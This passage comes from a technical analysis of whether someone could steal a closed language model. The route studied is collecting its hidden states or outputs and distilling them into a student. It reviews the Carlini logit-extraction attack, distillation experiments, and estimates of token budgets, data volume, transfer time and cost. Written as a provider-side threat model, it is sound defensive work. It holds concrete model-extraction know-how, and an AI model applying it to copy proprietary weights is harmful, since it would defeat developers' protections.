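Other obstacles would remain. Carlini and colleagues (2024) explain that attacks on ReLU networks do not scale to production language models because these models accept tokens rather than arbitrary numbers, use other activation functions, contain attention and normalisation, return outputs of limited precision, and are orders of magnitude larger. An attacker with hidden states could work on one layer at a time, but a single layer of the 405B shape still has 3.2 billion weights, about 2,700 times as many as the entire 2023 image classifier.

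The 2024 attack avoided most of these problems by starting at the other end of the model. The last step, from the final hidden state to the logits, is linear. After collecting more than d sets of logits, the attacker can factor them into two matrices, one of which is the output matrix W multiplied by an unknown d × d matrix. OpenAI gave permission for tests on its models, which produced these results:

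| OpenAI model | Width | Queries and cost to find the width | Queries and cost to recover the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million, $1 | Under 20 million, $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million, $2 | Under 40 million, $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million, $200 | Under 400 million, $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million, $800 | Under 400 million, $8,000 (estimate) |

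OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The attack relied on a setting that let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, which exposed logits that the interface otherwise hid. The paper reports no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer, which would hold about 0.5 per cent of the weights in a model with the 405B's shape.

A thief with the final hidden states could do slightly better. The thief would see both the input and output of the linear step, so there would be no unknown d × d matrix, and recovering W would work as in the three-dimensional example, but at full size. With complete logits, 16,384 tokens could be enough. With 128 logits per token, the thief would need at least 16 million tokens, and more for words that rarely reach the top 128. The thief could then use W to turn stored final states into the teacher's full probabilities.

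### Recovery from hidden states

Most of the recent theory on transformers still assumes access to outputs only. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) recovers the parameters of several heads by comparing the outputs for an input and its negative. Under extra conditions, it builds a one-layer transformer that behaves identically to the original. A user who can submit only text cannot make this comparison, because they cannot send the negative of a token.

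Sarangi and colleagues' experiments are the closest published test of the thief's position. They compare fitting a network to its final outputs with fitting each layer to its visible inputs and outputs. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers of four neurons and an unusually jagged output, fitting to the final outputs never produced a good copy, while fitting to the hidden states produced an almost exact one. For two attention layers with d = 4 and two heads each, nine inputs were enough with hidden states, compared with about 31 from outputs alone. The theorem guarantees success with 21 inputs, and counting parameters gives eight.

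Recovery came close to the minimum in that small case. But each layer had only 64 parameters, and the researchers left out feed-forward parts, normalisation and residual connections. They caution that their proof does not guarantee a fitting procedure will find the solution, and leave language models to future work.

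## Token counts in published training runs, and how many tokens hidden states save

The counting argument gives a minimum of about 200,000 tokens for stealing a dense model with the 405B shape, but nobody has a method that recovers the weights from so few. A thief would have to train a student instead, and no formula gives the token budget T for that. The best guide is the number of tokens used in published training runs.

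The published training runs used between about 16 million and 168 billion tokens, and much of the difference comes from how the student model started. Some students contain the teacher's weights, some start from random weights, and some are already capable models before distillation. The assumed thief has no access to the teacher's weights, so results for students that contain them do not apply to the thief's case.

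The same experiments give some evidence on the saving factor g. If output distillation needs 10 billion tokens to reach a certain score, and a student that also learns from hidden states needs 5 billion, g is 2. Researchers rarely measure g directly. Most train both students on the same number of tokens and compare their scores. Others report savings in training time, which also depends on how quickly the computer processes each token.

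### Students built from the teacher's weights

The most striking efficiency claim comes from *A Token is Worth over 1,000 Tokens* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a method called Low-Rank Clone. The paper's small models, trained on 10 to 20 billion tokens, matched or beat models trained on trillions.

The method keeps the teacher's weights fixed and learns how to shrink them. For each weight matrix in each layer, the trainer adds a projection matrix P, with as many rows as the teacher's width and as many columns as the student's. The student's version of the matrix is:

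W(student) = W(teacher) · P

Every student weight is a weighted sum of teacher weights. Training adjusts only the projections and a few normalisation parameters, which make up less than 1 per cent of the total.

At each training step, the trainer computes the student's weights from the current projections and runs the same text through both models. The trainer then measures the squared differences between the models on seven vectors in each layer: the query, the key, the value, the two feed-forward projections, and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. The total loss is the sum of these differences, a KL loss on the outputs, and the ordinary text loss. At the end, the trainer multiplies out the matrices and discards the teacher, leaving an ordinary small transformer.

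Low-Rank Clone does not need a separate learned matrix to compare vectors of different lengths, because P already does this job. Let a be the vector inside the feed-forward part, just before its last matrix, and suppose that the student reproduces it exactly. The student's output is then:

a · W(student) = a · W(teacher) · P

This is the teacher's output multiplied by P, so the two outputs match automatically.

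The table compares four of these students with other small models. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks, and those in the last two rows were calculated from the individual results.

| Low-Rank Clone student | Tokens | Compared with | Its tokens | Ratio | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, from Qwen2.5-3B | 20 billion | Qwen3-1.7B | 36 trillion | 1,800 | 65.0 and 63.2 |
| 1.5B, from Llama-3.2-3B | 10 billion | SmolLM2-1.7B | 11 trillion | 1,100 | 63.5 and 60.5 |
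| 4B, from Qwen2.5-7B | 18 billion | Minitron-4B | 94 billion | 5 | 70.3 and 68.3 |
| 2.7B, from Llama-2-7B | 10 billion | Sheared Llama 2.7B | 50 billion | 5 | 52.7 and 52.5 |

The "1,000" in the paper's title comes from comparisons with ordinary pretraining, as in the top two rows. It leaves out the tokens used to train the teacher, whose weights the student inherits. Minitron and Sheared Llama are fairer comparisons because they also start from a larger model, cut parts out of it and train what is left. The saving over them is about fivefold. That figure is not g either, because Low-Rank Clone changes both how the student gets its weights and what it learns from.

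An ablation (a test that removes part of a method) by Hao and colleagues comes closer. They trained students of Llama-3.2-3B on 2.5 billion tokens with and without the activation-matching terms. The full version reached a text loss of 3.0 in less than half the time it took without those terms. Matching activations adds work to every token, so the saving in tokens is probably at least as large, which would make g at least 2 at that point. But 3.0 is an early milestone, since the full version ended at 2.639. The student trained without the attention terms fell behind at first but later almost caught up, while the one trained without the feed-forward terms stayed behind. The experiment does not establish how many tokens a fully trained student would save.

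Removing the term for the feed-forward "gate" projection raised the final loss from 2.639 to 2.677, the largest effect of any single term, while removing the query or key term lowered the loss slightly. The most useful vectors were therefore inside the layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, these are the seven vectors that take 2.75 MB per token. A thief who received only the hidden state after each layer would not have them and might benefit less.

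Better text saved about as many tokens as activation matching did. A student trained on 10 billion tokens of web text filtered for educational value averaged 62.5 on the benchmarks. The same design averaged 62.1 when trained on 20 billion tokens that were filtered less strictly. T therefore depends on text quality as well as the method.

Benchmark averages also hide some losses. On a set of factual questions, the teacher scored 0.85 and the student 0.48. Switching off the 50 feed-forward neurons most active in the teacher cut its score by 27 per cent. Switching off the neurons in the same positions in the student cut its score by 31 per cent, while switching off 50 random neurons made almost no difference. The student evidently kept some of the teacher's knowledge in the same places, which is possible because its weights come from the teacher's.

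Yu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to show a use for the hidden states that DMI-Lib captures. They first trained Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, on half of HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense on which guessing scores 25 per cent. They then made students by copying 9, 18 or 24 of its layers at full width, trained the students on the same half, and used the other half for testing.

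| Accuracy on HellaSwag (%) | 9 layers | 18 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied layers, no further training | 26.0 | 26.5 | 41.8 |
| Training without the teacher | 29.5 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Logits only | 33.8 | 52.2 | 62.8 |
| Logits and hidden states | 36.2 | 55.1 | 64.8 |

The teacher scored 77.0. Training on logits alone added 4 to 9 points over training without the teacher, and hidden states added another 2 to 3. The gain from hidden states is consistent across sizes, but it covers one narrow task, and Yu and colleagues do not give the number of training tokens. Since the students trained with and without hidden states saw the same text, the result suggests that g is above 1 but does not show how far above.

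The smallest token counts in this group come from converting a finished model to a different architecture. *RADLADS* (Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025) replaces a transformer's attention with a recurrent alternative, which does a fixed amount of computation per token however long the text is. The student is an exact copy of the teacher except in its attention parts, which also start from the teacher's attention weights where the two designs allow it.

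Training then has three stages. First, each new attention part learns to reproduce the output of the one it replaces, using 100 million tokens. Next, the whole student learns to match the teacher's logits, using 250 to 700 million tokens. Finally, the student trains without the teacher on 100 million tokens of longer text. Goldstein and colleagues put the usual total at 350 to 700 million tokens and converted models of up to 72 billion parameters this way. Their best 7B student kept 92 per cent of the teacher's advantage over guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

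Earlier conversions used more tokens. By the same paper's count, SUPRA used 100 billion in a single stage and kept 22 per cent of that advantage. MOHAWK, which introduced a similar sequence of layer matching followed by logit distillation, used 3 to 5 billion and scored slightly below guessing on MMLU, although it did well on simpler tests. *RADLADS* used less than a hundredth as many tokens as SUPRA, but hidden states do not explain the whole reduction. Goldstein and colleagues also changed the recurrent design, the text and the learning rates, and report that each mattered.

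None of these token budgets applies to a thief who lacks the teacher's weights, because these students got most of their knowledge through those weights, without using any training tokens. Low-Rank Clone needs the teacher's weights to compute any of the student's. Yu and colleagues' students start with whole layers of the teacher. In a conversion, the student starts with the teacher's feed-forward parts and embeddings, where Goldstein and colleagues think most of the model's knowledge resides. The feed-forward part holds two thirds of the weights in the standard layer counted earlier.

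The Low-Rank Clone paper gives one indication of how much more training a student needs without the teacher's weights. A student that started from random weights and matched the teacher's attention activations and layer outputs, in the style of an older method called TinyBERT, took nearly 2.7 times as long as Low-Rank Clone to reach a loss of 3.0. The older method also processes fewer tokens per second (65,000 compared with 84,000 in a speed test), which implies that it needed only about twice as many tokens. A loss of 3.0 is an early milestone, and a student that starts with none of the teacher's knowledge may fall further behind later.

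### Students trained from random weights

The most careful test of training on hidden states without inherited weights is the Google DeepMind study that supplied the loss functions described at the start. Guigon and colleagues first trained a 3.4-billion-parameter teacher on 106 billion tokens of C4, a collection of English web text. They then trained students from random weights, using up to 108 billion tokens for those with 123 million parameters and up to 168 billion for those with 735 million.

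The researchers gave every method the same amount of computation and tested each under many settings. For each student size, they tried three learning rates, two temperatures and two balances between the text loss and the KL loss. They also varied the weight of the hidden-state term in the joint method and the share of computation given to the first phase of the two-phase method. They report 126 training runs in total.

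The table gives the best result for each method as log-perplexity on unseen C4 text, where lower is better. The teacher scored 2.397.

| Training method | 123M student | 735M student |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 3.063 | 2.639 |
| Output distillation | 3.005 | 2.609 |
| Outputs and hidden states together | 3.005 | 2.608 |
| Hidden states first, then outputs | 3.000 | 2.607 |

Training on both signals together made almost no difference. The two-phase method did slightly better than output distillation, by 0.005 for the small student and 0.002 for the large one. Both gains are less than a tenth of output distillation's gain over text alone, but they are fairly consistent. With matched settings, the two-phase method had lower perplexity in 44 of 48 comparisons and tied in three. The largest gains came with settings that were poorly suited to output distillation.

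Other tests had no consistent winner. On Wikipedia text, the two-phase method did better than output distillation for the small student (2.875 compared with 2.984) and worse for the large one (2.422 compared with 2.406). Results on five tests of common sense, word prediction and elementary science were also mixed. The study did not repeat runs with different random starting weights, so differences this small could be noise.

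The gain in perplexity gives a rough value of g. In the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, limited data adds 410.7 / D^0.28 to the loss, where D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, lowering the loss by 0.005 at 108 billion tokens is equivalent to training on about 5 per cent more data, and lowering it by 0.002 at 168 billion is equivalent to about 2 per cent more.

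However, the two-phase method also uses more tokens for the same computation. Its first phase runs only the lower half of the student, so for the 123M model each token takes 44 per cent of the usual computation. Using 5 per cent of the total computation on that phase covers about 12 billion tokens, and the whole run processes about 6 per cent more tokens than output distillation. These extra tokens cancel the gain, so g is about 1. The scaling law was fitted to models trained on different text and without a teacher, but no reasonable correction would turn gains this small into a large saving.

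These results conflict with many earlier papers that found consistent benefits from matching hidden layers. Guigon and colleagues offer several possible reasons.

- Earlier comparisons mostly gave each method the same number of tokens, although some ways of matching hidden states cost more computation per token.
- Most earlier work used encoders, which read a whole text at once and do not generate it, and trained them after pretraining or for a particular task. Such models already have well-formed representations to align.
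- Researchers who propose a new method often tune it more carefully than the output distillation they compare it with.
- The technique began with small image networks, and large transformers may need different loss functions or ways of connecting student and teacher.

The difference in accounting matters least to a thief, who cares more about tokens than computation. The joint method also needs so little extra computation that counting it cannot have hidden a large saving in tokens. Tuning is a stronger explanation. For the small student, output distillation ranged from 3.755 with the worst settings to 3.005 with the best, a spread 150 times the gain from hidden states. Seven of its 12 runs did worse than text-only training at the same learning rate. A researcher who had tried only one of those seven settings might have concluded that hidden states gave a real advantage.

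The researchers also suggest that matching hidden states gives the student a better starting point without changing what it can eventually learn. This would fit the Low-Rank Clone ablation, where the measured saving came early in training. It would also mean that g shrinks as the student approaches its best performance, which is the level a thief would want it to reach.

The study used a single teacher layer to save storage, which could have made hidden states look less useful than they are. By calculation, one layer's states for C4's roughly 150 billion tokens take about 770 TB at 16 bits, and all 34 layers would take 26 PB. More layers might have helped, but other recent work gives little reason to expect that capturing every layer is necessary. *DistillLens* (2026), which translates intermediate hidden states into next-token probabilities before comparing them, found that the benefit peaked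 at five intermediate layers. *MTA* (2026) notes that recent methods often match a sparse subset of layers and that logit distillation is still a strong baseline.

A thief could use this approach because it needs only outputs and hidden states from the teacher, but training a student of a useful size would take a very large number of tokens. The usual rule for an efficient training run, which Guigon and colleagues also use as their unit, is 20 tokens per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter student would need 1.4 trillion tokens. Guigon and colleagues gave their larger student 12 times as many tokens as the rule prescribes, and its perplexity was still 23 per cent above the teacher's.

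### Students that are already capable models

Because anyone can download capable models, a thief has little reason to train a student from random weights. A downloaded model can already write fluently, answer general factual questions and do some programming, so distillation would only have to transfer what the teacher does better.

*OPRD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested hidden states in on-policy distillation, where the student generates answers and the teacher is then run on them, so the student learns from its own mistakes. The usual version compares the two models' next-token probabilities along the answer. On-Policy Representation Distillation (OPRD) compares their hidden states instead.

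Training on hidden states should help for two reasons. First, the form of output comparison that takes the least compute uses only the token the student sampled, so it gives a noisy estimate of the gap between the models, δ. The useful part of the training signal shrinks in proportion to δ², while the variance of the noise shrinks only in proportion to δ, so noise dominates near the end of training, when δ is small. Comparing hidden states has no such sampling noise once the answer is fixed. Second, different hidden states can produce nearly the same probabilities, so training on outputs leaves some differences between the models uncorrected.

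In the main experiment, the teacher and student each had 1.5 billion parameters, 28 layers and a width of 1,536. The student was a reasoning model released by DeepSeek. The teacher was the same model after further reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers. The training loss compared the two models at all 28 layers, but only for the last 2,000 tokens of each answer. Scores are percentages of problems solved in American mathematics competitions, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem.

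| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 32.9 | 21.9 | 62.2 |
| Outputs, one token per position | 42.3 | 33.5 | 77.0 |
| Outputs, 16 likeliest tokens | 47.1 | 34.0 | 76.5 |
| Hidden states | 49.8 | 34.6 | 79.1 |
| Teacher | 50.8 | 35.6 | 79.5 |

The student trained on hidden states came within about a point of its teacher on each test, while output distillation levelled off at a lower score. Combining the two signals also helped. Adding a strongly weighted hidden-state term to the one-token output loss raised the AIME 2024 score from 42.3 to 50.2.

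Training took 500 steps, each with eight problems and two answers per problem, and the loss covered only 16 million tokens at most. The teacher had to process more than that, because computing the hidden states required all of each answer, and full answers averaged around 5,700 tokens by the end of training.

Training was also 1.44 times faster with hidden states, taking 563 minutes compared with about 812 for output distillation. Every method ran for 500 steps, so the speed-up did not save tokens. Each step was faster because the loss skipped calculating scores for 151,000 vocabulary entries. The output-only students did not reach the hidden-state student's final scores in those 500 steps, which suggests that g is above 1 but does not give its value.

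Much of this success comes from the close relationship between the two models. Before any training, their last-layer hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 95 per cent (100 per cent would mean that they pointed in the same direction). Most of the remaining difference was towards the end of the answers, so the researchers compared only the last 2,000 tokens. Between models with different architectures, Yang and colleagues found a similarity of about zero, even when the vectors had the same length. A thief would benefit from such a close match only if the closed model descended from an open one.

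For less similar models, the researchers built a "bridge". They ran 2,000 problems through both models and, in each teacher layer, found the eight directions along which hidden states varied most. They then trained a linear map from the student's hidden states to the teacher's coordinates along those directions. They froze this map and the teacher's projection, and trained the student to match the teacher in the eight-dimensional space. The bridge's average similarity was 95 per cent with eight dimensions but only 77 per cent with 2,048, presumably because the extra directions are specific to each model.

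The test used Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has fewer and narrower layers, as the student. Training with the bridge raised the student's average score across the three competitions from 2.8 to 11.2 per cent. Output distillation with one token per position raised it to 15.3 per cent, and the teacher scored 35.9 per cent. Using the bridge first and output distillation afterwards gave 13.6 per cent, still lower than output distillation alone.

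Yang and colleagues put more weight on another measure, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. On this measure, the bridge and output distillation tied at 30.8 per cent, and combining them reached 33.9. They attribute the bridge's lower average to the student's output matrix, which the bridge does not train. The hidden-state student also wrote much shorter and less repetitive answers. Despite these advantages, a thief who wanted a reliable copy would care more about the average, and on that measure hidden states saved no tokens. The teacher and student came from the same developer and shared a vocabulary, so a closed frontier model might be harder to match.

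Next-token probabilities are hard to compare directly when the teacher and student have different vocabularies, because the two models split text into different tokens. With Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning as the teacher, standard on-policy output distillation collapsed, while the bridge raised the Qwen student's score from 2.8 to 5.0 per cent, compared with the teacher's 50.0. The thief could instead train on the teacher's text, which does not require a shared vocabulary.

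*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) gives a training budget for transferring a reasoning skill this way. Its method finds stretches of text whose start and end points match in both tokenizers, then compares the probabilities the two models give them. The teacher was an 8B model specialised in mathematics, and the student was Google's general-purpose Gemma 2 2B.

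Averaged over two mathematics tests, the teacher scored 74.6, the best student 53.3, and Google's instruction-tuned version of the student 8.7. Training on the text alone, without the teacher's probabilities, reached 51.7, so almost all the improvement came from good worked solutions. The paper reports training on about 0.6 billion tokens, but its listed settings (5,000 steps of 64 sequences, each up to 1,024 tokens) come to at most 0.33 billion. The method can add a hidden-state loss, but the paper found this particularly useful only in some cases where the two models shared an architecture.

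### Estimates of T and g

None of these experiments copies a frontier model's full range of abilities into a capable student, so T for that has to be extrapolated. The mathematics run used 320,000 sequences, or 0.33 billion tokens at 1,024 tokens each. Reasoning models now write longer answers, and at the OPRD student's average of 5,700 tokens, the same number of sequences would come to 1.8 billion tokens. If the abilities worth stealing amount to ten skills as broad as mathematics, and the tokens needed for each can simply be summed, T is about 3 to 20 billion.

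The number of skills, ten, is arbitrary, and T is proportional to it. Skills may overlap, which would reduce the total. But none of the capable students here trained on programming, and long tasks in which a model uses tools could need far more text than a mathematics problem. The student in the mathematics run also stopped well short of its teacher, so closing the gap would take more data.

For g, a range of 1 to 2 is reasonable. The lower end comes from the DeepMind study and is consistent with the Qwen experiment, in which hidden states saved no tokens as measured by average accuracy. The upper end comes from the Low-Rank Clone ablation and is a high estimate for a thief, because that student had the teacher's weights and the saving came early in training. A larger g is possible if the student and teacher derive from the same earlier model.

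In the table, "measured" means researchers reported the figure, and "inferred" means it is a calculation or judgement based on their results. The training-time column compares runs with hidden states to runs without them.

| Student | T | g, in tokens | Training time | Available to the assumed thief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-Rank Clone, 1.5B to 4B | 10–20 billion (measured) | At least 2 early in training (inferred) | Over 2 times less to an early milestone (measured) | No |
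| Layers copied from the teacher | No figure | Above 1 (inferred) | No figure | No |
| Teacher with its attention replaced | 0.35–0.7 billion, with layer matching on 0.1 billion (measured) | No separate figure | No figure | No |
| Random weights, 123M and 735M | 108 and 168 billion (measured) | About 1 (inferred) | Equal computation by design | Yes |
| Random weights, 70B | At least 1.4 trillion (inferred) | About 1 (inferred) | No figure | Yes |
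| Capable model, teacher derived from it | Up to 16 million (inferred) | Above 1 (inferred) | 1.44 times less (measured) | Only with a shared ancestor |
| Capable model, different architecture | No figure | No saving on average accuracy (inferred) | No figure | Yes |
| Capable model, mathematics from outputs | 0.3–0.6 billion (measured) | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes |
| Capable model, ten broad skills | 3–20 billion from outputs alone (inferred) | 1–2 (inferred) | No figure | Yes |

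## The size, duration and cost of a whole transfer

The earlier results combine into one formula for V, the volume of hidden states that the thief would have to export:

V = (T₀ ÷ g) × b ÷ c

The token budget T is T₀, the number of tokens that output distillation would need, divided by the saving factor g. The term b is the number of bytes per token when the thief captures every layer at 16 bits per number, and the compression factor c accounts for capturing fewer layers or using fewer bits. Suppose that output distillation needs 2 billion tokens and g is 2, so T is 1 billion. For a model with the 405B shape, b is 4.13 MB. If the thief captures only one of the 126 layers at 16 bits, c is 126 and the data volume V is 33 TB.

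Some of these terms are much more certain than others. Anyone who knows the model's width and depth, as the provider does, can calculate b exactly. Part of c comes from storing numbers in 8 bits, and researchers have measured the error this causes but not its effect on a student. The rest of c depends on the thief's choice of layers. The range for g, 1 to 2, is inferred from a few experiments, and the range for T₀, 3 to 20 billion tokens, is a guess extrapolated from a single mathematics run.

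The formula also assumes that g and c are independent, but training a student on one layer's activations may save fewer tokens than training it on every layer's.

### From 100 million to 100 billion tokens

The table applies the formula to the two model shapes, using 16 bits per number and four bytes per token of text. T is the number of tokens after any saving from g.

| T | Text | DeepSeek-V3, one layer | DeepSeek-V3, all layers | 405B, one layer | 405B, all layers |
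|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.4 GB | 1.4 TB | 87 TB | 3.3 TB | 413 TB |
| 1 billion | 4 GB | 14 TB | 874 TB | 33 TB | 4.13 PB |
| 10 billion | 40 GB | 143 TB | 8.7 PB | 328 TB | 41 PB |
| 100 billion | 400 GB | 1.4 PB | 87 PB | 3.3 PB | 413 PB |

The text for a billion tokens fits on a cheap memory stick. For a model with the 405B shape, one layer of hidden states for the same tokens takes up 8,192 times as much space as the text, and all layers take up about a million times as much. The single layer would be 40 times as large as the model's weights. On present evidence g is at most about 2, so hidden states can reduce the number of tokens a thief needs, but the thief would still have to transfer far more data than with text alone.

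### Transfer time

A network link of 10 Gbit/s carries 1.25 GB per second, or 108 TB per day, if nothing else uses it and it never pauses. These are the resulting times:

| T | DeepSeek-V3, one layer | DeepSeek-V3, all layers | 405B, one layer | 405B, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 19 minutes | 19 hours | 44 minutes | 3.8 days |
| 1 billion | 3.2 hours | 8.1 days | 7.3 hours | 38 days |
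| 10 billion | 32 hours | 81 days | 3.0 days | 1.0 year |
| 100 billion | 13 days | 2.2 years | 30 days | 10 years |

A 100 Gbit/s link would take a tenth as long. Sending the activations for a billion tokens from a model of the 405B shape would then take 3.8 days for all layers, or 44 minutes for one layer. On the slower 10 Gbit/s link, the text itself would take about three seconds and the model's weights 11 minutes.

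When all layers are sent, the link limits the speed. At 10 Gbit/s it can carry the 405B shape's states for only about 300 tokens per second, which is very little for a large serving system. When one layer is sent, it can carry 38,000 tokens per second, and the teacher may then be slower than the link. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists a limit of 500 simultaneous requests to V4-Pro for an ordinary account. If each request produced 50 tokens per second (an assumed speed), the model would need 11 hours to write a billion tokens, longer than the 7.3 hours needed to send one layer's states. Models read existing text much faster than they write new text, so a thief who supplied the text would wait less.

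### Inference, network and storage bills

Developers charge different prices for text that a model reads (input tokens) and text that it writes (output tokens). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's most capable generally available model. OpenAI charges the same for its top model, according to *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026). A billion input tokens therefore cost $8,000, and the amounts in the tables cost from $800 to $800,000. If the teacher has to write the text, each figure is five times as high.

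Batch processing, in which results come back later, might halve the cost. Anthropic's rate card for its previous generation, the 5.1 models, gives a 50 per cent discount for it. At the low end of the market, DeepSeek charges $0.66 per million input tokens for V4-Pro outside peak hours, or $660 per billion. These prices are all for text. A research programme might charge nothing for inference or charge extra for hidden states.

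Cloud companies also charge for data that leaves their network. Jon Toor of the storage company Cloudian lists Amazon's usual American rates, which start at $0.09 per GB after a small free allowance and fall with volume to $0.05 in the higher tiers. Sending one layer's states for a billion tokens of the 405B shape would cost about $2,800, and sending all layers about $210,000. The account that sends the data pays this fee, so a provider that ran its model on Amazon's machines would see it on its own bill, though it might pass the cost on. The fee would be lower if the data only moved between Amazon's regions. AWS's *Amazon S3* uses $0.02 per GB in a worked example. At that rate, sending all layers would cost about $83,000.

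The third cost is storage, for which Toor gives Amazon's standard rates as $0.021 to $0.023 per GB per month, depending on volume. At those rates, storing the activations from one layer would cost about $750 a month, and from all layers about $87,000 a month.

Buying hard drives instead would pay off after about two months, not counting servers, power and spare copies. A 30 TB hard drive cost $1,216 in August 2026, according to figures from the storage vendor VDURA reported in Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*. Data from all layers would fill 138 of these drives, which would cost $168,000 in total. The same capacity in solid-state drives, at $22,600 each, would cost $3.1 million. The hard drives may be hard to get at that price because the two large manufacturers, Seagate and Western Digital, have sold out of their data-centre models through 2027. VDURA has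 an interest in the comparison because it sells systems that combine both kinds of drive, but *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) also reports that both kinds have doubled in price.

Training the student then requires reading all the stored data back. At 10,000 tokens per second, this would take 0.33 GB per second for one layer of the 405B shape and 41 GB per second for all layers. Lieberum and colleagues ran into this problem at a smaller scale when they trained sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B. Training a single autoencoder without delays took more than 1 GiB per second, so they built a system of shared servers that let several training jobs use each read from disk.

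A thief could avoid most of the storage by training on the states as they arrive and then discarding them, but would have to request them again for a second run. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. At the list prices above, this holds for one layer of the 405B shape, where a month of storage costs $750 and repeating the inference costs $8,000. It does not hold when all layers are stored, because a month of storage then costs $87,000 while the inference still costs $8,000.

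### Which assumption matters most

The table compares the terms by changing them one at a time from a middle case with the DeepSeek-V3 shape, T₀ of 10 billion tokens, g of 1.4, and four layers at 16 bits. In the middle case, the volume is 410 TB, which would take 3.8 days to transfer at 10 Gbit/s.

| Term | Range | Volume | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers captured | 1 to 61 | 102 TB to 6.2 PB | 61 |
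| T₀ | 3 to 20 billion | 123 to 819 TB | 6.7 |
| g | 2 to 1 | 287 to 573 TB | 2 |
| Bits per number | 8 to 16 | 205 to 410 TB | 2 |

The number of layers has by far the largest effect. The thief would export 11 TB in 2.4 hours with every term at its lowest, and 17 PB in 162 days with every term at its highest.

The thief chooses the layer count and the provider can observe it, but nobody knows T₀. Estimates of T₀ run from 0.3 billion tokens for mathematics alone to at least 1.4 trillion for a 70B student trained from random weights. That is a factor of more than 4,000, far more than the layer count can account for. A provider could improve its estimate most by measuring how many tokens it takes to transfer a particular skill from its own model to an open one. Measuring g more precisely would change the answer by at most a factor of two, unless someone finds a much better training method.

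### Three routes to the same capability

Suppose output distillation needs 10 billion tokens to give a student the abilities the thief wants, and the teacher generates all of them at $40 per million. The table compares text alone with hidden states from the 405B shape. The last column adds transfer at $0.05 per GB and one month of storage at $0.021 per GB, assuming the thief pays for both.

| Route | Tokens | Data | Time at 10 Gbit/s | Inference | Total cost |
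|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 10 billion | 40 GB | 32 seconds | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| One layer, g = 1 | 10 billion | 328 TB | 3.0 days | $400,000 | $423,000 |
| One layer, g = 2 | 5 billion | 164 TB | 1.5 days | $200,000 | $212,000 |
| All layers, g = 1 | 10 billion | 41 PB | 1.0 year | $400,000 | $3.3 million |
| All layers, g = 2 | 5 billion | 21 PB | 191 days | $200,000 | $1.7 million |

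The totals for all layers are too low if the transfer runs at 10 Gbit/s, because the thief would have to store the first data for much longer than a month.

Capturing all layers is a poor choice in both cases. Even if it halved the number of tokens, it would cost four times as much as text and take half a year. Whether capturing one layer is worthwhile depends on g. At the top of the range for g, it would save nearly half the money, but at the bottom it would add $23,000 and three days of heavy traffic for no benefit.

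Using fewer tokens would also reduce the cost of training the student, but this saving is small. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a 70B student would need 4.2 × 10²¹ operations for 10 billion tokens. Assuming each GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second and costs $3 per hour, this would cost about $9,000. Halving the tokens would save about $4,400 on training, compared with $200,000 on inference.

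### When hidden states would be worth taking

The break-even value of g follows from the same costs. Let p be the price of inference for one token, and s the extra cost of sending and storing its hidden states. Text alone costs T₀ × p. With hidden states, the thief pays for fewer tokens but more for each, a total of (T₀ ÷ g) × (p + s). The second sum is smaller when:

g > 1 + s ÷ p

The table gives the threshold at the same transfer and storage rates. The last column covers cases where the teacher only processes existing text, for example when the student generates the answers.

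| Capture | s, per million tokens | g needed if the teacher writes ($40) | g needed if the teacher reads ($8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, one layer | $1.02 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 405B, one layer | $2.33 | 1.06 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3, all layers | $62 | 2.6 | 8.8 |
| 405B, all layers | $293 | 8.3 | 38 |

None of the experiments on students available to the thief supports a g of 2.6, let alone 8.3. If the provider paid for the transfer and the thief only for storage, taking all layers of the 405B shape would still need a g of 3.2. An intermediate number of layers looks more plausible. *DistillLens* found the greatest benefit at five layers, which would need a g of about 1.3 when the teacher writes the text.

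For one layer, the threshold is low enough that a modest saving would cover the cost. But for student models the thief could use, the best evidence is that g is about 1. Guigon and colleagues add that matching hidden layers makes training more sensitive to its settings, which may outweigh the benefit in practice. The thief would have to tune those settings, and each failed attempt would take time and computation.

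A cost comparison also leaves out the largest difference between the routes, which is who can use them. Anyone with an account can collect text, while only a few approved researchers could request hidden states, and the provider would have each one's name and employer on file. If g is near 1, a thief who took hidden states would give up an ordinary customer's relative anonymity and send thousands of times as much data to get roughly the same student. I would therefore expect a rational thief to choose text.

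One thing that could change that choice is a token limit that the thief can't pay to raise. If a research programme offered free inference but only a billion tokens, the list price would no longer matter, and the thief would want as much as possible from each token. With g at 2, the allowance would be equivalent to 2 billion tokens of text.

The thief may also already have the data. A researcher who collected hidden states for a legitimate project has already paid for the transfer and storage, so s is zero and any g above 1 makes the states worth using. The researcher might decide to copy the model long after exporting them.

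A larger g would also change the choice. The thief might get one if the closed model shared an ancestor with an open one, or if someone found a better training method. However, Guigon and colleagues think it may take a breakthrough for hidden states to matter much in pretraining.

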